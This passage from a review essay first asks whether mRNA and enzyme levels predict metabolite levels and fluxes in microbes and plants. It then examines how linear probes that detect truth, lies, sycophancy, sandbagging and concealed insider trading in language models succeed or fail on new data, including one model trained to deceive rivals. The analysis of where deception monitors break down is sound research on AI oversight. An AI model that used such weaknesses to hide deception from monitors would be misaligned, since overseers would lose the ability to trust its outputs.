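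The metabolite just before the missing enzyme often did change. In 18 of the 29 strains, the enzyme's substrate (the metabolite it consumes) more than doubled, while the products were more stable. A build-up of substrate can partly make up for lost enzyme. In the simplest standard model, the flux $J$ through an enzyme is

$$J = kE\,\frac{S}{K+S},$$

where $E$ is the amount of enzyme, $S$ is the amount of substrate, and $k$ and $K$ are constants. The fraction $S/(K+S)$ is the enzyme's saturation, or how much of its maximum speed it is using. Suppose saturation is 10 per cent and the cell loses four fifths of the enzyme. The flux recovers completely if saturation rises to 50 per cent, which takes a ninefold increase in $S$. But an enzyme that was already more than 20 per cent saturated can't recover fully in this way, because saturation can't exceed 100 per cent. Donati and colleagues note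 that most of these enzymes seem to be close to saturated in living cells, so they leave open how much the extra substrate helped.

### How three metabolites compensate

In three strains, Donati and colleagues traced the compensation to a particular metabolite.

Cells use the enzyme CarAB to make carbamoyl phosphate. They combine some of it with ornithine to make the amino acid arginine, and use the rest to make building blocks for RNA and DNA. With less CarAB, there is less carbamoyl phosphate to combine with ornithine, so ornithine accumulates. In this strain it rose 512-fold. Ornithine also binds to CarAB and makes it work faster, so the buildup speeds up the remaining enzyme.

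Donati and colleagues estimated that the extra ornithine would raise CarAB's activity by 92 per cent. In a cell that had lost four fifths of its CarAB, this would raise capacity from 20 per cent of normal to about 38 per cent, still far from full compensation. They also simulated the pathway with 1,000 different sets of constants. When the model included the effect of ornithine on CarAB, the flux stayed above 95 per cent of its starting value in 796 of the simulations. Without that effect, it fell to about half on average. In the real bacteria, ornithine rose within 40 minutes, while arginine and two of the RNA building blocks remained roughly constant for at least two hours.

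**S-adenosylmethionine.** The enzyme MetE makes methionine, which the cell converts into S-adenosylmethionine (SAM). When SAM is plentiful, it binds to the protein MetJ, which then suppresses the genes for the whole pathway. Losing MetE lowered SAM, which released the genes from MetJ, and every other enzyme in the pathway became more abundant.

To test whether the increase in the other enzymes helped the bacteria, Donati and colleagues added SAM to the culture, which should keep MetJ active and prevent the increase. The bacteria grew worse, even though they were short of SAM. Added SAM had no effect on the same strain when the interference was off, so it wasn't simply toxic.

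Only two of the 30 strains had low SAM, and they were also the only two with more of the enzymes that produce it. In these strains SAM was controlling the genes, so someone who assumed that more mRNA for a pathway means more of its product would have predicted the opposite of what happened.

The enzyme Gnd consumes 6-phosphogluconate, so this metabolite accumulated when Gnd was scarce. The cell apparently turned some of it into gluconate, which rose nearly fourfold. Gluconate blocks a protein that suppresses the genes for an alternative pathway that also consumes 6-phosphogluconate, so those genes became more active.

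Here too, the researchers tested the proposed mechanism by intervening on it, deleting the gene for the enzyme that turns gluconate back into 6-phosphogluconate. Gluconate rose further, the enzymes of the alternative pathway became more abundant, and 6-phosphogluconate fell. This is what we would expect if gluconate was the signal.

In all three cases, some metabolite had to change a lot to keep others stable. Whether mRNA can predict a metabolite's level after such a perturbation therefore depends on the metabolite. Predicting no change might work well for arginine, but for ornithine it would be wrong by a factor of 512.

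Compensation also has limits. When the bacteria's level of the enzyme Ppc fell, two metabolites that inhibit it fell 13-fold and 16-fold. Donati and colleagues estimated that this made the remaining Ppc about four times as active, which would nearly cancel a fivefold loss. But Ppc was still among the seven targets whose loss affected growth soonest. The inhibitors fell because the cell was running out of substances it makes from Ppc's product, so the damage had already begun by the time the compensation was strong.

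### How much of a change in flux comes from the enzyme

Regulation analysis is a way of measuring how far the amount of an enzyme accounts for a change in its flux. For nearly any enzyme, flux is the amount of enzyme multiplied by some function of everything else that affects its speed:

$$J = E \cdot f(M).$$

$M$ stands for the levels of substrates, products, activators and inhibitors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for a change between two conditions,

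$$\Delta \ln J = \Delta \ln E + \Delta \ln f(M).$$

Dividing by $\Delta \ln J$ gives

$$1 = \rho_h + \rho_m, \qquad \rho_h = \frac{\Delta \ln E}{\Delta \ln J}.$$

The hierarchical coefficient $\rho_h$ is the share of the change in flux that comes from the change in the amount of enzyme, which depends on all the steps between gene and protein. The metabolic coefficient $\rho_m$ is the remaining share. If flux doubles while the enzyme rises by 20 per cent, $\rho_h = \ln 1.2 / \ln 2 \approx 0.26$.

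| Flux | Enzyme | $\rho_h$ | $\rho_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Doubles | 1 | 0 |
| Doubles | Rises by 20% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Doubles | Stays the same | 0 | 1 |
| Doubles | Falls by half | −1 | 2 |

$\rho_h$ can be low even when an enzyme and its flux correlate perfectly. For example, if the enzyme always rose by 20 per cent when the flux doubled, $\rho_h$ would be only 0.26.

Chubukov, Uhr and colleagues (2013), in *Transcriptional regulation is insufficient to explain substrate-induced flux changes in Bacillus subtilis*, applied the method to a soil bacterium growing on eight combinations of nutrients. They measured fluxes with heavy carbon and inferred the amount of each enzyme from its mRNA, after correcting for how fast growth dilutes proteins. Of the 28 fluxes they could compare, 17 changed at least fivefold between the lowest and highest condition. They plotted $\ln E$ against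 $\ln J$ for all the conditions together, rather than comparing two at a time, and used the slope as $\rho_h$.

They examined 46 combinations of a flux and an enzyme. In only four did the points fit a line well with a slope that they couldn't distinguish from 1. All four were in the citric acid cycle, and two of them involved parts of the same enzyme. No reaction had an estimated $\rho_h$ above 1. Enzyme and flux changes differed most in the pentose phosphate pathway, a side route for breaking down sugar, where most enzymes varied by less than 50 per cent while fluxes varied 20-fold or more. Even if enzyme and flux had always moved together there, $\rho_h$ could hardly have been more than $\ln 1.5/\ln 20$, about 0.14.

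The enzyme levels are estimated from mRNA, so some of the mismatch could come from the step between mRNA and protein. That would matter for studying how enzymes work, but it makes little difference for predicting flux from mRNA alone.

Chubukov and colleagues also measured 35 metabolites to test whether substrates drive the fluxes instead. Adding substrate levels to the analysis made almost no difference for most reactions. They conclude that much of the control must come from activators, inhibitors, or chemical modifications of the enzymes. Measuring mRNA does not directly reveal any of these.

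Machado, Herrgård and Rocha (2015), in *Modeling the Contribution of Allosteric Regulation for Flux Control*, used the same method on Ishii and colleagues' *E. coli* data. Only three reactions had a $\rho_h$ above 0.5. In a strain lacking the gene *ppsA*, the flux through Ppc increased greatly even though the amounts of Ppc and its main substrate had fallen. A rise in a metabolite that activates Ppc could explain this increase. In most other cases, there weren't enough measurements to determine what was controlling the flux.

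Conversely, a $\rho_h$ of 1 doesn't prove that the enzyme controls the flux, as Chubukov and colleagues point out. A cell might have plenty of an enzyme and still produce more of it whenever the flux rises, perhaps to keep metabolite levels steady. Reducing the enzyme would then have no effect on the flux.

### When mRNA does track flux

mRNA is much more informative about reactions that cells switch on and off. In Chubukov and colleagues' experiments, the proteins that take up a particular nutrient were far more abundant when that nutrient was present, in several cases by up to 100-fold. Two enzymes that the bacteria need only when they have to make sugar showed similarly large changes. But among the three conditions in which the bacteria did need them, their levels hardly changed while the fluxes did. So the mRNA indicated whether the pathway was in use, but not how much material was going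 through it.

This may help explain why Çakır, Kırdar and colleagues (2007) reached a more favourable conclusion about yeast in *Effect of carbon source perturbations on transcriptional regulation of metabolic fluxes*. They compared yeast growing on glucose with yeast growing on ethanol, acetate or lactate. Growth on any of these three requires the cells to run parts of their metabolism in reverse. For at least three quarters of the genes in central metabolism, mRNA changed in the same direction as the calculated flux.

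Their evidence for a closer match is weaker. The fluxes came from a model of which routes the network makes possible, not from measurements. Çakır and colleagues also removed the worst-fitting points until $R^2$ reached 0.60. They had to remove at most six of the 45 points for the changes of nutrient, but 19 for a change in oxygen supply. The same genes in the same organism tracked flux after one kind of perturbation and mostly failed to after another, so a good result with one perturbation is weak evidence of a good result with the next.

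### Flux is not metabolite level

These flux studies do not directly show whether mRNA predicts metabolite levels. If the flux and every enzyme in a pathway double, $\rho_h$ is 1 throughout, but metabolite levels can stay the same. If the flux doubles while the enzymes stay the same, something in $M$ must have changed, quite possibly a metabolite level, but the mRNA for those enzymes doesn't reflect the change. A low $\rho_h$ therefore suggests that the enzymes handling a metabolite will predict its level poorly, but a high $\rho_h$ doesn't necessarily mean they will predict it well.

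Schwender, König and colleagues (2014), in *Transcript abundance on its own cannot be used to infer fluxes*, measured all three quantities in two varieties of oilseed rape, one of which stores more oil and the other more starch. They grew embryos of both in identical conditions, so the differences came from the plants' genes. In fewer than half of the reactions where flux differed significantly did the substrate or the product also differ. The results include nearly every possible combination:

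| Step | Flux | Metabolite level |
|---|---|---|
| Adding phosphate to sugars | Higher in the oil-rich variety | Sugar phosphates also higher in the oil-rich variety |
| Turning ADP-glucose into starch | Higher in the starch-rich variety | ADP-glucose lower in the starch-rich variety |
| Breaking down triose phosphate | About the same | Triose phosphate different |
| Making storage oil | Higher in the oil-rich variety | Acetyl-CoA, the raw material, about the same |

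The acetyl-CoA result may partly reflect a limit of the measurement. Plant cells make fatty acids in a separate compartment, but the researchers could only measure the total acetyl-CoA in the whole cell.

The mRNA did not match the fluxes well either. Schwender and colleagues found 127 reactions for which the mRNA clearly indicated more activity in one of the varieties, but the calculated flux agreed for only 27 of them. For most of the reactions that make fatty acids, the oil-rich variety had more flux but less mRNA.

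The count of 27 out of 127 is probably imprecise, because a model supplied the fluxes for most of the network and Schwender and colleagues counted even tiny differences as real. Fourteen of the 27 matches are in pathways for making amino acids, which the model ties to the total amount of protein in the embryo. Since the oil-rich variety had slightly more protein, the model gave all of these reactions more flux, so they are closer to one independent match than to fourteen. The mismatch in fatty acid synthesis is harder to dismiss, because oil content was the main difference between the two varieties.

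### Predicting from many enzymes at once

The flux studies compare a reaction with its own enzyme, and the tumour atlas compares a metabolite with one gene at a time. These may be the wrong comparisons. Zelezniak, Vowinckel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Machine Learning Predicts the Yeast Metabolome from the Quantitative Proteome* that enzyme levels largely determine metabolite levels, but that many enzymes act together, so each one looks unimportant on its own.

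A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose the logarithm of a metabolite's level is the sum of contributions from $n$ enzymes, which vary independently and contribute equally to its variance. Each enzyme then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the metabolite. With nine enzymes, the correlation is 0.33, so each enzyme accounts for only 11 per cent of the variance, although together they account for all of it.

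Zelezniak and colleagues made the same point with a detailed simulation of how yeast breaks down glucose. Changes in enzyme levels caused every change in metabolite levels in the simulation, yet the correlation between the two was only 0.35, on a measure that compares how two datasets group the samples. The correlation between metabolites and fluxes was above 0.8. A low correlation between single enzymes and metabolites is therefore not evidence that enzyme levels are unimportant.

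They then tested the idea on 97 strains of yeast, each lacking a different kinase. Kinases are enzymes that regulate other proteins by attaching phosphate to them, and deleting one usually disturbs much of the cell. On average, a deletion changed the levels of 56 metabolic enzymes. The researchers found that growth rate, an obvious possible common cause, could explain less than 10 per cent of these changes.

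For each metabolite, they trained several kinds of model to predict its level from the enzymes near it in the reaction network, and tested the models on strains left out of the training. The median $R^2$ was 0.55, and the best-predicted metabolites, tryptophan and ornithine, reached 0.75. Cavicchioli and colleagues' results with mRNA in cancer cell lines imply an $R^2$ of only about 0.18. For most metabolites, adding enzymes more than one step away from those that handle the metabolite directly didn't improve the predictions.

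The models also passed a test on other researchers' data from yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Zelezniak and colleagues compared the enzymes that had been important in their models of an amino acid with other enzymes that handle the same amino acid. Deleting the important ones caused a wider range of changes in amino acid levels ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$). So some of the enzymes that were important in the models do affect metabolites. The test did not check whether the models could predict the size or direction of a change.

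I think this is the best reply to the pessimistic results. It is largely convincing about single-enzyme correlations, but less convincing as support for predicting metabolites from mRNA in perturbed cells.

The most obvious reason is that the models used measured proteins, which skips the step from mRNA to protein. Zelezniak and colleagues compared their protein data with mRNA data from an earlier study of such strains and found a significant correlation, though weaker than in studies that measured both in yeast under the same conditions. They did not report how well mRNA would have predicted the metabolites.

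The $R^2$ of 0.55 is probably also a little too high. The researchers tried 12 algorithms for each metabolite and kept the one with the smallest error on the left-out strains, which is apparently the same error they reported. With only 97 strains, some algorithms will have been chosen partly by luck. In a separate test, the researchers predicted all the metabolites of each strain in turn and were within 25 per cent of the true value 70 per cent of the time. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the average level across strains would have been just as close.

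Zelezniak and colleagues also conclude that enzyme levels account for more than half of the regulation of metabolites. A cross-validated $R^2$ can't establish this, because it doesn't show which layer is the cause. In Donati and colleagues' MetE strain, low SAM caused the increase in the pathway's enzymes. A model trained on many strains like that one could predict SAM very accurately from those enzymes, even though the enzymes were responding to SAM. The kinase deletions were permanent, so the yeast's enzymes had time to adjust to the metabolites before the measurements, and some of the models' accuracy may come from that adjustment.

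A predictor trained on cells that have had time to adjust could work quite well on most archived tumours, whichever layer is the cause, because these tumours have carried their mutations for years and their cells have adjusted too. It would be riskier to use it on a biopsy taken a few hours after the first dose of a drug, when some metabolites may already have changed but the enzymes haven't yet responded.

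Researchers could test this by training a model on permanent deletions and then using it to predict metabolites at several times after a sudden knockdown like those of Donati and colleagues. If the model relied on enzymes that respond to metabolites, its predictions should be poor at first and improve as the cells adjust. Repeating the test with mRNA instead of proteins would show how accurate the predictions remain with the data biologists usually have.

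## Reading a model's internal state from its activations, on familiar and on new data

Researchers can test probes under many kinds of data shift because changing a language model's prompt and running it again is faster than changing a cell and measuring it again. Probes are often nearly perfect on held-out examples of a familiar kind, but their scores on unfamiliar kinds range from perfect to far worse than guessing.

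### How to train a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They collect labelled statements, perhaps 600 true and 600 false, run the model on each one and record the activations at one layer. The layer produces a vector for every token, so the researcher picks one token or averages over several. This gives one vector $h$ of several thousand numbers for each statement, plus its label.

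The simplest probe uses the difference of means, $w = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$, and scores a new statement as $w \cdot h$. Logistic regression instead predicts a probability,

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The two methods can give quite different weights. Suppose true statements average 1 unit higher than false ones on one coordinate and 3 units higher on another, but the second coordinate varies so much for other reasons that the 3-unit difference hardly helps tell them apart. Difference of means still gives the second coordinate three times the weight of the first, while logistic regression relies almost entirely on the first.

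In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared both methods on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They chose logistic regression at layer 33, with activations averaged over the tokens of the statement. Each activation vector in this model has 8,192 numbers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested whether a probe for one kind of truth works on others. They used statements that are true by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of behaviour that most people would call ethical or unethical. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out statements of its own kind, and probes for each of the five kinds also worked well on the other four. These transfer scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer and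 method that transferred best among the same five kinds.

Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding a biography of a user with relevant expertise who preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. For the "expectation-inverted" dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labeled its false statements honest and its true ones lies, because the user expects false statements.

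Probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both datasets. In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, so it tended to get the order backwards. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

So at least one direction in the activations works for every dataset, though finding it may have required labelled examples of each kind of lie. It might also be a mixture of narrower directions, each useful for a few datasets and harmless on the rest. The joint probe can't simply be decoding factual truth, because a perfect detector of factual truth would score 0 on the expectation-inverted dataset, where the labels are reversed. To do well on that dataset as well as the others, the probe has to use something closer to whether a statement fits what the prompt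 calls for.

### Why some probes transfer

Two probes rank everything identically if their weight vectors, $w_A$ and $w_B$, point the same way, but a large angle between the vectors does not necessarily mean that the probes rank the data differently. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations in their data vary substantially in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 possible dimensions. Weights in the other dimensions hardly affect the scores, although they count fully towards the angle.

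Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this with $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This fraction is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

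Suppose the activations have two independent coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the probes have weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. The ordinary cosine is $(1 - 9)/10 = -0.8$, which suggests that the probes nearly always disagree. The Mahalanobis version is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9) \approx 0.83$. Both probes give the same weight to the high-variance coordinate, so they rank inputs similarly.

For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on one with a probe trained on the other. The Mahalanobis similarity between the two probes accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well the first probe worked on the second dataset, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity.

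The 98 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because a probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, so a probe that agrees with its scores is nearly always accurate too. Researchers also need labelled data from the new domain to train this second probe, and with those labels they could calculate the first probe's AUROC directly. The measure explains well why transfer succeeds or fails, but researchers can't use it to predict transfer to a domain without labels.

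Ying and colleagues found that the relation between kinds of truth also depends on training. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models that developers make by training them further. Probes for factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. A probe that detects sycophancy moderately well before this further training could therefore be close to useless afterwards.

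### The instruction matters more than the facts

To detect deception rather than false statements, many researchers train probes on instruction pairs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person, then insert a factual statement as if the model had written it. They repeat this with the same statement, but instruct the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to predict which instruction preceded the statement. The researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe can use "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, which could be "largest" or "smallest".

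They varied four choices across 2,000 probes trained on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice. They then repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

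These percentages depend on which options the researchers tried. They wrote dozens of instruction pairs, ranging from white lies to forgery, but tried only three layers on Gemma-2-9B. If they had included the earliest and last layers, the choice of layer would probably have mattered more.

Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets in which the model wrote its own honest and deceptive responses. The standard instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and a single pair selected on a small validation set reached 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is an upper limit, because they chose by performance on the same data. They also split each dataset in half and picked the best of 16 probes on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a random choice, so the choices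 were not just luck.

The dataset with the most room for improvement consists of questions that pressure the model to deny something it knows. The standard probe scored 0.374 on it, while a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. On a game in which the prompt explicitly asks for lies, probes trained with either kind of instruction scored about 0.98.

Because the choice of facts mattered so little, transfer from one subject to another is an easy test for a probe. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on lies about geography, science or history told by a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. All six transfers between subjects had an AUROC of 1.000. But every lie followed the same role-play prompt and every honest answer followed a short direct question, so, as Nyoma notes, the probe could have separated them by prompt alone. In a harder test, Nyoma changed both the model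 family and the method of eliciting lies, and the mean AUROC was 0.821. That result is harder to attribute to a single template, although the prompts for lies still differed from those for honest answers.

### Eight probes on role-play

A prompt can also lead a model to state falsehoods without asking it to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. They asked each persona roughly 100 questions, also collected each model's ordinary answers to them, and kept 8,916 responses after checking. They then tested eight probes from earlier work.

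Most of these probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. However, every false answer came after a persona prompt and every true answer after a standard assistant prompt, so a probe could reach these scores by detecting which prompt was used. To rule that out, the researchers placed the same true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

They also tested whether probes confuse truth with following instructions. For example, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one is in square brackets, "[11]".

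| How the developers trained the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Asking the model afterwards whether it lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
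| Simple facts, plus correct answers that break instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Some of its training examples contain an instruction to give the wrong answer, followed by either a right or wrong answer, and the labels depend only on the facts. On the last test, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 except one whose developers had deliberately reversed its direction. Evidently many of these probes respond to whether an answer complies with the prompt, which usually coincides with honesty in ordinary conversation.

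The new probe's perfect score on that test is not very impressive, since its training data already separated truth from compliance. The persona result is better evidence, but a true answer after a flat-earther prompt also goes against the prompt, much like the training examples. It isn't clear how the new probe would do on a kind of lie its training didn't cover, and good scores on these tests don't guarantee that it would do well. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe that relies on a follow-up question was nearly perfect on all three tests for this kind of confusion, yet scored 0.171 when both answers came after the persona prompt.

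### Lost information or a changed relation

A probe can fail on new data for two main reasons. The activations may no longer contain the information, or they may contain it in a form the probe's weights miss. Training a new probe on labelled examples of the new data can help tell these apart. If the new probe works, the activations still contain the information, but in a different form. If it also fails, the information may be gone, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it.

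In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 uncertainty probes, which predict how likely a model's answer is to be correct. They tested the probes on data that differed from the training data to various degrees and scored them by the prediction-rejection ratio. To calculate it, they discarded answers, starting with those the probe rated least certain, and tracked the average correctness of the rest. The ratio is 1 if this works as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random.

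The table shows results for a small neural network that uses the activations of a middle layer. The bottom row instead uses the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which needs no training.

| Training data | Short answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Short answers, Gemma-2-9B | Long answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Long answers, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
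| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (answer's own probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers, the probe was at best slightly better than the untrained alternative on familiar data, and much worse on new data. For long answers, it had some success on familiar data and almost none on new data.

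But linear probes still performed well when the researchers trained and tested them on each dataset separately. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contained information about correctness, but that the relation between the two had changed from one dataset to another, which is called concept shift.

Some choices in building a probe make little difference on familiar data but a large difference on new data. On familiar datasets, averaging over the response's tokens scored 0.58 and using only the last token scored 0.57. After training on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B's probe by only 0.09 on familiar short answers, but by 0.49 after training on several datasets from a different task. Someone who tuned a probe only on familiar data would therefore have little reason to avoid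 the final layer.

### How a probe can get everything backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a relation can change while the information stays. The prompt contains a secret bit, either 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be decoding either one.

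In a simplified case, the activations have one coordinate for the true bit, $t$, and one for the prescribed answer, $a$, each equal to 1 or −1. A probe's score is $w_1 t + w_2 a$. With allies, $a = t$, so any positive weights give a perfect ranking. With rivals, $a = -t$, so the score is $(w_1 - w_2)\,t$. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 still rank every case correctly, while 0.4 and 0.6 rank every case backwards. No test on allies could distinguish these two probes, because both give a score of $t$ there.

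Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it answered falsely to every rival in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, but a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The second probe had labelled examples of deception and about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels. It does show that the true bit was still decodable, but the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may only have been reading a copy of the input. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it was decoding something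 the model had computed. However, the model didn't reliably deceive rivals in that version.

Retraining a probe can also make a stable relation look unstable. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions for the game and trained a new probe on allies for each. These probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A fixed probe, trained with another wording, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one instruction, both the new probe and the fixed one were perfectly accurate on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one scored 0.986. So most of the variation came from the retraining, not from changes in the activations.

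The fixed probe isn't always the better choice. Jayabahu trained a probe on stated bits and applied it to calculated ones, where it scored as low as 0.282, while new probes trained on the calculated bits reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results, which makes it easier to tell what has changed.

### Finding the part that transfers

If the information is still there, researchers might be able to find it without labelled examples from the new domain. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. In two, the model may conceal insider trading, and in the third it may deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

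They started with principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. They kept the first 100 and tried to find a small subset on which a probe trained on role-play would also work outside role-play.

| | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Probe trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

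A search that added one component at a time found subsets of 8 to 15 components on average that performed nearly as well as the probes trained on the new data. The weights on these components came only from role-play examples, but the search used labels from the new dataset to choose the components. It therefore shows that a transferable part exists, but not how to find it in a new domain.

Yoo and Skapars then tried a method that needs no labels from the new domain. They gave a language model the role-play examples at each end of every component and asked it to rate how well the contrast between them would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78 per cent of the gap to the search. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25 per cent of the gap.

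The components most important to the original probe transferred no better than the full activations, which is consistent with the probe having relied heavily on features specific to role-play. The method is promising but far from established, because it was tested on only one model with one training dataset, and the easiest of the three targets left little room for improvement.

### Language and topic instead of proficiency

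A retrained probe may also succeed because it has found a different shortcut. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, show how easily this can happen. They trained probes to predict how well people write in a foreign language, using 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. The activations came from seven embedding models, language models that turn a text into a vector for tasks such as search.

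Their measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| | Held-out essays from the same collections | Essays from an unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
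| Baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On new collections, the average probe was barely better than counting words and letters.

The collections differ greatly in their ratings. Of the 806 Italian essays, 775 are at the two levels just above beginner. In one English collection, 373 of 488 essays are at upper-intermediate level or higher. A probe that detected only the language or the topic could therefore predict the level quite well without any information about the writer's skill. Similarly, a model that only distinguishes tumours from normal tissue can appear to predict metabolites.

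Some of the drop may come from the ratings and the metric rather than the probes. One collection averages the ratings of three raters, another uses the level of the course the student was attending, and a third derives its levels from comparisons between pairs of essays, so the same essay might receive different ratings in different collections. Kappa also falls when a probe orders the essays correctly but places them all one level too high.

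### Moving a probe to a related model

The studies described so far changed the data but usually kept the same model. Developers also replace models regularly, and it would be convenient to keep using an old probe on the new model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether this works for probes that detect harmful requests. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

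Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on text written by a stronger reasoning model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

This is less strange than it seems. If the two groups of scores follow bell curves with equal spread and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

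$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. In the simplest case, rotating the direction by an angle $\theta$ multiplies $d$ by $\cos\theta$. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to $d = 1.81$. A 30° rotation reduces $d$ to 1.57, which still gives an AUROC of 0.87.

On the distilled models, the real probes kept between 88 and 98 per cent of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the angles predicted in all four cases. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that hardly affect the probe's score. Ying and colleagues' measure allows for the same effect by giving little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary.

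Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Changing the prompts reduced accuracy far more than changing the model did.

| Base model | XSTest, base model | XSTest, distilled model | OR-Bench, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.702 |
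| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.840 |

On OR-Bench, a classifier that used only the text of the prompt scored 0.640, not much less than the probe on Llama-3.1-8B. On XSTest, the best such classifier scored 0.728, and the probes' advantage over it was much larger. The probes seem to detect partly whether a request is harmful and partly whether it merely sounds harmful.

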